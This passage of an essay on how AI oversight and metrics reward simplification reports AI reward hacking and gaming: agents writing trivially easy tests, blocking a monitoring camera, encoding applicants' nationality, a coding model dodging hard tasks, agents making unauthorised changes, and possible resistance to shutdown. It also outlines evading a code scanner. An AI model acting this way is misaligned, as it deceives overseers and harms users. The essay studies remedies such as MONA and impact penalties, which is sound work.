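Floridi is more worried about envelopes that spread across whole societies. He compares people and their technology to a couple in which one partner is hardworking but inflexible and the other is flexible but increasingly lazy, so the flexible partner ends up doing all the adapting. People may likewise adapt to a machine because that is the easiest, or sometimes the only, way to make things work. Enveloping looks much less benign when the people who have to adapt gain little from the machine and can't opt out.

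### The pull of checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of scores, and automatic checkers supply them cheaply. AI therefore tends to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer. Those improvements attract users, money and prestige, which gives people a reason to make more of their work checkable. Developers then have more tasks to train on. This cycle can occur even when each step is sensible and no AI system is steering people.

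Mathematics is furthest along this route. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The website Left to Solve offers 57,410 open problems to AI agents and promises that "a proof checker, not a person" will decide which answers count. So far, only 1,939 of them, about 3%, have a statement in Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems chosen so that a custom program can check any solution, and Epoch sells access to these programs. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to rank problems by importance, though it warns that the ranking isn't an expert consensus.

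Putting problems into this form takes judgement. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom compiled a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. A proof checker can confirm that a proof fits a formal statement, but not that the statement captures what Erdős meant.

Bloom's list was a useful simplification. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 problems on it changed from "open" to "solved", and some of them turned out to have had solutions for years. That would have been hard to notice while the problems were scattered across old papers.

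Other parts of mathematics are harder to list. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls a theorem of his own that was straightforward to prove. The hard part, which a checker doesn't score, was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state.

### The dispute over mathematics

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

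The medallists' argument is close to Goodhart's original warning. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress in understanding because nobody could do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. That link between solutions and understanding depended on people doing the work. If AI produces solutions faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems may keep rising while understanding doesn't. The medallists also fear that students will lose the problems they use to learn how to do research.

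The number of solved problems has risen. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems its model had tried, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) said that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

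The medallists were complaining about what such counts leave out, so these figures don't contradict them. But the figures cast doubt on the cruder worry that AI pushes mathematics towards whatever is easiest to check. A counterexample is often the easiest result to check, because one number that breaks a rule disproves it. Yet most of OpenAI's 372 results were general proofs, and Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples. Lean is probably part of the reason, since it lets a computer check long, general proofs as well. To that extent, people have expanded what can be checked instead of limiting mathematics to what was already easy to check.

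Some of the new proofs also contain ideas that people can use. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports finding one of his favourite tricks, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He calls the solutions "deeply creative". In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood all 372 papers would find new uses for them, some practical, and he sees this as one more reason to keep human understanding at the centre. OpenAI made the proofs harder to understand than necessary. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of them came with the prompts and a summary of what the model had tried.

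Not every mathematician agrees that solutions are a proxy for understanding. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who try to understand in order to solve problems. For the second group, a solved problem is at least part of the goal, and Gowers doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong.

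Gowers agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the differences between successive cubes. The attempt failed, but it helped him understand difference sequences far better when a teacher later covered them. A child can still learn this way from a problem that AI has solved, but a doctoral student, who needs a new result, may not be able to. Willison quotes a warning that good open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion", though the supply isn't fixed, because new theorems also raise new questions.

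In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that ideas of understanding have changed before. Mathematicians build on the classification of finite simple groups, for example, even though it runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. In the other response, Levent Doğan blames the profession. Universities counted papers and citations long before AI could write papers, so he finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly argues that the economics of the field rested on mistaking results for its real product before anyone trained a model.

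Doğan seems largely right about where the measure came from. AI companies didn't invent the habit of ranking mathematicians by the problems they solve. But a poor measure does less damage when it is hard to optimize for. When solving a major problem took years of human thought, the person who solved it nearly always understood something new, so departments could reward the solution without much harm.

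So far the benefits to mathematics are easier to see than the harm, because the theorems are permanent and the loss of understanding is still mostly a forecast. That loss would become real if universities kept hiring by counts of results, because young mathematicians would then have little reason to spend a year explaining somebody else's proof, or an AI's. Oversight is part of the reason AI companies worked on famous problems, since developers need tasks they can score. But these problems also make good publicity, and companies might have pursued them even if proofs were harder to check.

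### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. AI can still draw researchers towards some questions and away from others, because it works best where there is plenty of data.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analyzed 41.3 million papers from the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders more than a year earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics across science as a whole, and with scientists engaging 22% less with one another's work.

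A young scientist could be right to adopt AI even if science as a whole loses by it. Individual papers might be no worse than before. The loss would be in the questions nobody asks, which don't appear in a list of publications.

The 4.63% effect is small, and whether it is harmful depends on which topics researchers dropped. Science would lose little if they gave up dead ends, but it could lose a lot if they abandoned young fields that hadn't yet collected much data. The careers figures are hard to interpret because ambitious, well-funded scientists may have been the first to try AI. Fashion may also explain the narrowing, since researchers crowded into popular topics long before they had these tools.

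Most of this narrowing probably happened because scientists found it convenient to study topics with plenty of data, where their tools worked. Nobody had to supervise an AI system for that to happen. The study therefore supports Floridi's more general point that people adapt to what their machines can do, but it isn't good evidence that oversight simplifies the world. Much of the work it covers also predates today's AI agents, which can collect data and run experiments as well as analyse existing data. These agents could open up neglected topics or make the crowding worse.

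### Twice as many code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before merging it.

This goal is easy to game, because an engineer can double the number of pull requests by splitting each change in two. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company met its goal of doubling them.

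The engineers don't seem to have cheated. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and tiny ones became less common. New features and bug fixes grew faster than total output. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output barely changed when the target was introduced, and rose only as each developer started using AI and then used it more. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use. The rest of the doubling affected everyone at once, so they can't say what caused it.

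People checked the code less carefully. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The target gave no credit for careful review, so this looks like the neglect of unmeasured work that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. A simpler explanation is that AI made code easier to write and reviewers ran out of time, which could have happened without any target. The harm is also uncertain. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. But neither figure would show whether anyone will still understand the code in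 three years.

The gains also varied with the age of the code. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. A company that sees such figures has a good reason to rewrite its old programs so that AI can work on them, which would be enveloping in Floridi's sense. Rewriting could improve the programs, since old code is often bad, but it could also remove odd-looking fixes that somebody added for a reason.

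Writing more code doesn't necessarily mean producing more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

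| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A manager could therefore truthfully report that AI had raised output seventeenfold, by 180%, or by 30%, depending on the measure. The gain is smaller for measures closer to something a customer can use.

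Demirer and colleagues explain this with a chain of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a stage where code and human effort count equally, doubling the code without changing human effort would raise the stage's output by about 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because people still have to decide what to build, review it and release it.

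Even the number of releases may overstate the benefit. The researchers looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Some may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves.

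Most of this is wasteful at worst. Developers wrote more code because writing it had become easy. This would become harmful simplification if employers started paying for lines or commits, because developers would have a reason to do less of the slow work that gets software to users. The company He and colleagues studied chose a measure from the middle of the table, which is safer than counting lines but still not a close measure of what its customers wanted.

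### What people show an AI assessor

People being assessed, such as job applicants, present themselves differently when they think the assessor is an AI. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse tested this in *AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior* (PNAS, 2025). Across 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants, people who expected an AI assessor stressed their analytical side and played down their intuition and emotions, compared with people who expected a human one. They did so because they believed that AI values analytical qualities more, and the effect weakened when the researchers got people to question that belief.

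Unlike the French peasants, who knew that the assessor would count their windows, these applicants were guessing what the employer's AI would score, and they may have guessed wrong. If a care home that wants warm, patient staff uses an AI to screen applicants, kind people who guess wrong might hide the quality the home wants, and its records would still be an accurate account of what they said.

That would harm the home, its residents and the applicants it wrongly turned down. Still, people have always tailored themselves to an interviewer, and somebody facing a human may exaggerate their warmth just as much. The experiments show that people answer human and AI assessors differently, but not which answers are more honest or that anybody's personality changed after the assessment. The cause here is clearly assessment and not convenience, but the AI is doing the judging, so the case is better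 evidence about people under AI oversight than about people overseeing AI. Laws requiring employers to disclose their use of AI could make the effect more common, although applicants have good reasons to want to know.

This adaptation can also make the world harder for an AI to interpret. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system that relies heavily on old patterns gives people a reason to break them. When an employer starts screening by algorithm, candidates rewrite their CVs, recruiters adjust their criteria, and HR departments change their procedures. If every applicant sounds analytical, the employer can no longer use that to choose between them.

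Whether people make things easier or harder for an AI depends largely on whether they want it to assess them accurately. A mathematician who states a problem in Lean wants the checker to get it right, but a job applicant wants the job even if the AI misjudges them. Competition offers some protection against the tidy, fully measurable world that critics of planning in Scott's tradition would fear, because people who are competing change their behavior in response to how they are measured.

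The protection fails when the people doing the checking also adapt. Trivedi and colleagues imagine junior radiologists who learn from scans that an AI has already marked up, while their senior colleagues lose the skill to notice what the AI misses. Both groups confirm its suggestions, and the AI learns from their confirmations. Doctors and the AI would agree more and more often even if the hospital missed as many tumours as before, and this would happen without anyone gaming the system.

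## Whether oversight can be designed not to reward simplification

In principle, a designer can stop training from rewarding harmful simplification by removing any one of four conditions: the system can change what the score measures, it gets credit for doing so, this is easier than honest improvement, and the overseer doesn't see the loss.

Removing the first condition is sometimes simple. For example, a company can stop its help-desk AI from editing the page people use to contact the help desk. But many agents are useful because they can change things, so most research is on removing the credit or exposing the loss.

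### Giving no credit for changing people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Under the paper's method, the designer estimates how the delicate part would have developed under some default behaviour, then scores each of the agent's actions as if that part had developed that way. The agent can still change people's beliefs, but it gets no credit for the results.

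In the simplest test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. The new method scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing them earns no points and the agent takes the long path.

They also tried the method on the toy news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built, treating users' interests as delicate. Those interests drifted more slowly, and the recommender stayed about as accurate. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more drift in the end. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so no method stopped the drift, and even a recommender that chose articles at random changed their interests a little.

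Removing the incentive to change people helps only if the system doesn't change them much by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability, and think it is hard to prove. The method also relies on a simulation or strong assumptions, because experiments alone can't isolate these effects over more than one step.

Someone must also decide what counts as delicate. The researchers left out users' loyalty because a recommender should be free to win it by good service, and their method did not appreciably affect how loyalty changed. But the help desk's form works by driving away awkward users, so a designer would need to protect the mix of users as well as their interests.

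### Approving each step in advance

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that come later, so an agent can learn to make its future tasks easier. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead trains agents using only the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's rating of how useful the step will be, given without seeing its results. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

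They compared the two methods on three tasks, with the same feedback for both.

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then a program that passes them | Correct but very easy tests, and programs that did badly on separate, better tests | Lower training scores, but better programs |
| Remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | Summaries whose tone gave the nationality away | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
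| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | The agent blocked the camera and scored twice | The agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone |

The first task is the closest to simplification. Making the tests easy is technically tampering, because the tests are part of the scoring, but every test was correct and only the hard cases were missing. In the loan task, the researchers invented data in which nationality always predicted the right decision. When two applicants had identical finances, the agent described the Welsh one favourably and raised doubts about the English one.

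MONA can't stop an agent from gaming its score in a single step. At Cursor, the coding model Composer avoided hard tasks by issuing one invalid command, or by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Both seem to be single steps, so MONA probably wouldn't have prevented them.

The overseer must also base approval on judgement, not on results. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on what a frozen copy of the model later decided, the agent went back to hinting at nationality. Relying on judgement limits what the overseer can learn from experience. A manager who thought a long form would collect useful details would approve it, and foresters would have approved planting spruce in rows.

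Good approval may also be hard to automate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that agents in the original camera experiment cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after training with MONA. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with a program that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In his best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. That run had 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments had about a million, so the agent may have learned too little.

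Even with a good overseer, MONA limits what an agent can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that expert players first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent that needs approval in advance would be unlikely to learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They intended it for much stronger systems.

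### Charging for side effects

Another approach makes the agent pay for disturbing its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a reward of this kind:

total reward = reward for the task − β × (distance from a baseline)

The number β sets the size of the penalty for a disturbance. With a suitable β, an agent crossing a room walks around a vase, because breaking it would save only a moment, but an agent making an omelette still breaks the eggs. Krakovna and colleagues measure distance by how many situations the agent has made harder or impossible to reach, so breaking a hundred vases brings a larger penalty than breaking one.

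The baseline is hard to choose. One option is the world as the agent first found it, but in one example this leads an agent in a sushi restaurant to take a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it, because eating is irreversible. Another option is the world in which the agent never acted, but then an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt will put it back afterwards, so that the vase breaks as it would have done anyway. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, but doing nothing can itself be dangerous, for instance when the agent is driving a car.

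A penalty for change also discourages good changes. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a hypothetical chemical plant that pays for every kilogram of waste. Its AI controller might choose a process that releases a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste. If the controller found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, a penalty for change would discourage it from doing so. At the help desk, a penalty for changing who arrives would apply equally to the off-putting form and the useful help page.

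Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, an agent does no such damage if it keeps every unmeasured feature unchanged, because any rise in the score is then a real gain. In the example with happiness and beauty, an agent that started with three units of each and had to leave beauty alone would stop at a total of 6.58, compared with the best possible 6.64. But keeping beauty at three units requires someone to measure it, and beauty is missing from the score because it couldn't be measured.

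A narrower rule would penalise only unauthorised changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 AI models on 201 office tasks, each with a list of the changes its user has authorised. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting in a weekly series is not allowed to cancel the whole series. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. A score based only on finishing the task would have missed the unauthorised changes in those successful runs. The problem was worst for ambiguous requests, where the models should have asked a question first but acted without asking 38.8% of the time.

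This rule allows good changes if somebody thought to permit them, but permitted changes can also do harm. An AI allowed to redesign the help desk's enquiry page could still add the long form.

### Counting the people who left

An overseer can expose the loss by scoring the system on a fixed starting group. In the invented help desk example, that group is the 1,000 people who had a query at the start of the week, whether or not they reached the desk.

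| | Now | Option A: better answers | Option B: a long form | A useful help page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of queries at the desk resolved | 84% | 86% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Share of the 1,000 people helped | 84% | 86% | 80% | 90% |

Option B now scores 800 out of 1,000, or 80%, which is worse than doing nothing. The help page scores highest, but only if someone finds out what happened to the hundred people who never contacted the desk. If the overseer counted them all as failures, the page would also score 80%, and the company would scrap a good idea. Phoning 20 of the hundred would be enough here, because the page helped all of them and the form helped none.

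This is a simple relative of path-specific objectives, because it gives the system no credit for changing who turns up. The best real-world evidence comes from California and Wisconsin, where death rates also included people who never had surgery and doctors didn't seem to avoid sicker patients.

Often nobody knows who belongs in the group. A help desk can count the people who open its enquiry page, but not those who heard that the form was tedious and never tried. A benefits office may not know how many people qualify. The help desk's queries next week will come from different people, and if the product has changed, those queries may be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to the AI.

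The overseer could choose a group that the system can't influence, such as everybody who bought the product. But if the group is too broad, ordinary variation easily hides the effect. If the company has 100,000 customers and the form means 40 fewer of them get help in a week, the share helped falls by only 0.04 percentage points.

The system may also control who counts as a member of the group it reports on. A hospital that must report on all its heart attack patients still decides who gets that diagnosis. Reporting on a fixed group works best when someone else defines the group and keeps the list.

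### Hidden measures and random inspections

Overseers can also keep some measures out of training. Farquhar and colleagues had set aside some good tests, and without them would not have discovered that ordinary training had produced bad programs. Public bodies can also withhold tests. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST unveiled a platform that will grade AI models in selected areas on "exclusive data" (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers don't have this data, so they should find it harder to train on it.

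A hidden measure loses its value if people start to select for it. If a company always releases the version that does best on a secret test, its versions will gradually come to suit that test, even if the test is never used in training. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria. For example, an agent that loses reward whenever a scanner finds malicious code might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A monitor that alerts a person without affecting the reward doesn't teach the agent to do this.

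Secrecy also doesn't help if the hidden test covers the wrong people. A secret set of queries taken from the help desk's log would contain nothing from the people who gave up.

The writer Dan Davies recommends using measures to decide where to look. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, he suggests using several overlapping measures, retiring them regularly, and investigating strange readings thoroughly rather than rewarding or punishing people for them. Some inspections should also be random, so that nobody can prepare for them. At the help desk, 30 long interviews with randomly chosen members of the original 1,000 would have a 96% chance of including at least one person who gave up at the form. But if the form had put off only one person in a thousand, a large service would need about 3,000 interviews for a 95% chance of finding one. Random inspection is therefore good at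 finding common harms but likely to miss rare ones, even when they are severe.

### Measuring the goal itself

Davies thinks many people draw the wrong lesson from Goodhart. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, he points out that Goodhart was writing about a proxy, the money supply, which the British authorities tried to control because it had moved with prices and economic activity. A vaccination programme that aims to reduce smallpox cases can keep using the number of cases to judge its progress, because its target is the thing people actually want rather than a proxy. On this view, "teaching to the test" is mostly a failure to test for the right outcome.

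The advice is good where it applies, and waiting times in England support it, since patients want shorter waits. But a reader of Davies's later post replied that people can count only detected or reported smallpox cases, and that an official could reduce that number by testing fewer people. Another said it is impossible to test what people really want from education. Davies himself says that direct targets don't prevent every kind of gaming.

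A direct target can also cover too few people, as New York's figures on deaths after bypass surgery did. The smallpox target is safer because it covers everyone in the country, so a health service can't improve its figures by choosing which patients to treat.

Ideally, Davies would specify the result and the available resources, then let whoever does the work choose the method. He admits that this requires trust. An overseer who already trusted an AI system that much would hardly need most of these remedies.

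### Changing the score, or stopping in time

A poor score does less harm if an agent doesn't pursue it for long. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that a person can regularly give the agent a new score, which counts whatever currently adds the most value for the resources it uses.

Suppose that in the example of happiness and beauty, an agent scored on happiness has reached 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, for a total of 6. Adding a little beauty now takes a quarter of the resources needed to add the same amount of happiness, so the person starts scoring beauty instead. The agent trades happiness back for beauty, and the total rises to 6.64 when the amounts of happiness and beauty are equal. If the person waits too long to change the score again, the agent keeps trading until there is no happiness left.

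The guarantee holds only if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. If it might waste resources, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The person also has to know which features matter most at each moment. Neth objects that this means measuring every feature, along with the true value, and that people use proxies because they can't do so.

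Neth suggests a less demanding rule called "chill optimization". People use the best score they have, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and then look for a better score. They only need to know whether life is getting better or worse, not by how much. In the example that starts with three units of each, an overseer who stopped the agent at the first sign of decline would keep nearly all the possible gain, while one who noticed the decline only after the agent had traded away a whole unit of beauty would have gained nothing.

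The biggest difficulty with this rule, as Neth recognises, is that harm can take a long time to appear. German foresters who followed it would have seen no reason to stop during the first crop of spruce. Things may also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster. In other cases, the law may require an office to keep using a score that has failed. An AI system might resist being switched off, though Neth thinks preventing this is easier than finding a perfect score.

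Overseers can also reduce the pressure by making honest improvement easier, as England did with its extra money for hospitals.

### Institutions that question their own measures

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, starts from the view that every measure will eventually decay and makes three proposals for how institutions could notice when this happens.

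The first is that overseers should regularly review their own categories. A company that judges its platform by user engagement would bring together engineers, independent researchers and affected users to ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure. At the help desk, such a group might think to ask about people who never got through. The essay gives a partial precedent from the US Food and Drug Administration. Under its guidance, companies set out in advance how they will change an AI-enabled medical device and how they will check each change. But these plans are more about revising the device than revising what the regulator counts.

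The second proposal is to use several measures that can conflict, without combining them into one score. If the help desk reported the number of people it helped as well as the share of queries resolved, the form would raise the share but lower the number, which would prompt somebody to ask why. The help page would produce the same conflict, so the measures would start an inquiry but not settle it. Neth adds that even a set of measures can leave something out.

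The third is an expiry date for every major benchmark, after which the benchmark no longer counts unless somebody shows that it still measures what it should. Warning signs would include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, or gains that don't appear in real use.

These proposals would make oversight harder to game, but also less predictable. A company facing new measures every year couldn't plan ahead for them the way English hospitals could for their targets. A regulator that keeps revising its categories may look arbitrary, or may give in to companies that lobby for easier ones. The essay suggests using several evaluators with different interests to guard against this, but nobody has yet tested the whole design on AI.

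### Monitoring after release

Simplification is especially hard to detect before release, because a system in a laboratory has no real users to drive away. According to Issues in Science and Technology, a NIST report of March 2026 found that testing before release had become sophisticated while monitoring after release lagged far behind. Experts didn't share a vocabulary for it. The report sorts monitoring after release into six kinds: whether the system works, how it runs, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it follows the rules, and how it affects society at large. A help desk that lost its hardest cases might pass most of these checks. The loss would most likely show up in the checks on how people interact with the system or how it affects society.

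Progress since then has been limited. NIST (2026) announced in June that a mathematical proof supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems to keep them secure, but security is only one of the six kinds. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents as future work. A month later, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warned that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

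The European Union's AI Act goes further by legally requiring companies that supply high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, for many systems until as late as December 2027. It is too early to know how well these requirements work.

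Incident reports are poorly suited to detecting problems caused by simplification, because they record distinct events such as a crash or a wrongful arrest, not a hundred people separately giving up on a form. Regulators could instead require a benefits office to publish how many people start a claim and never finish it, and to let an outside body contact a random sample of them. That would reveal the effect of an off-putting form, though it would miss anyone who had heard about the form and never started a claim.
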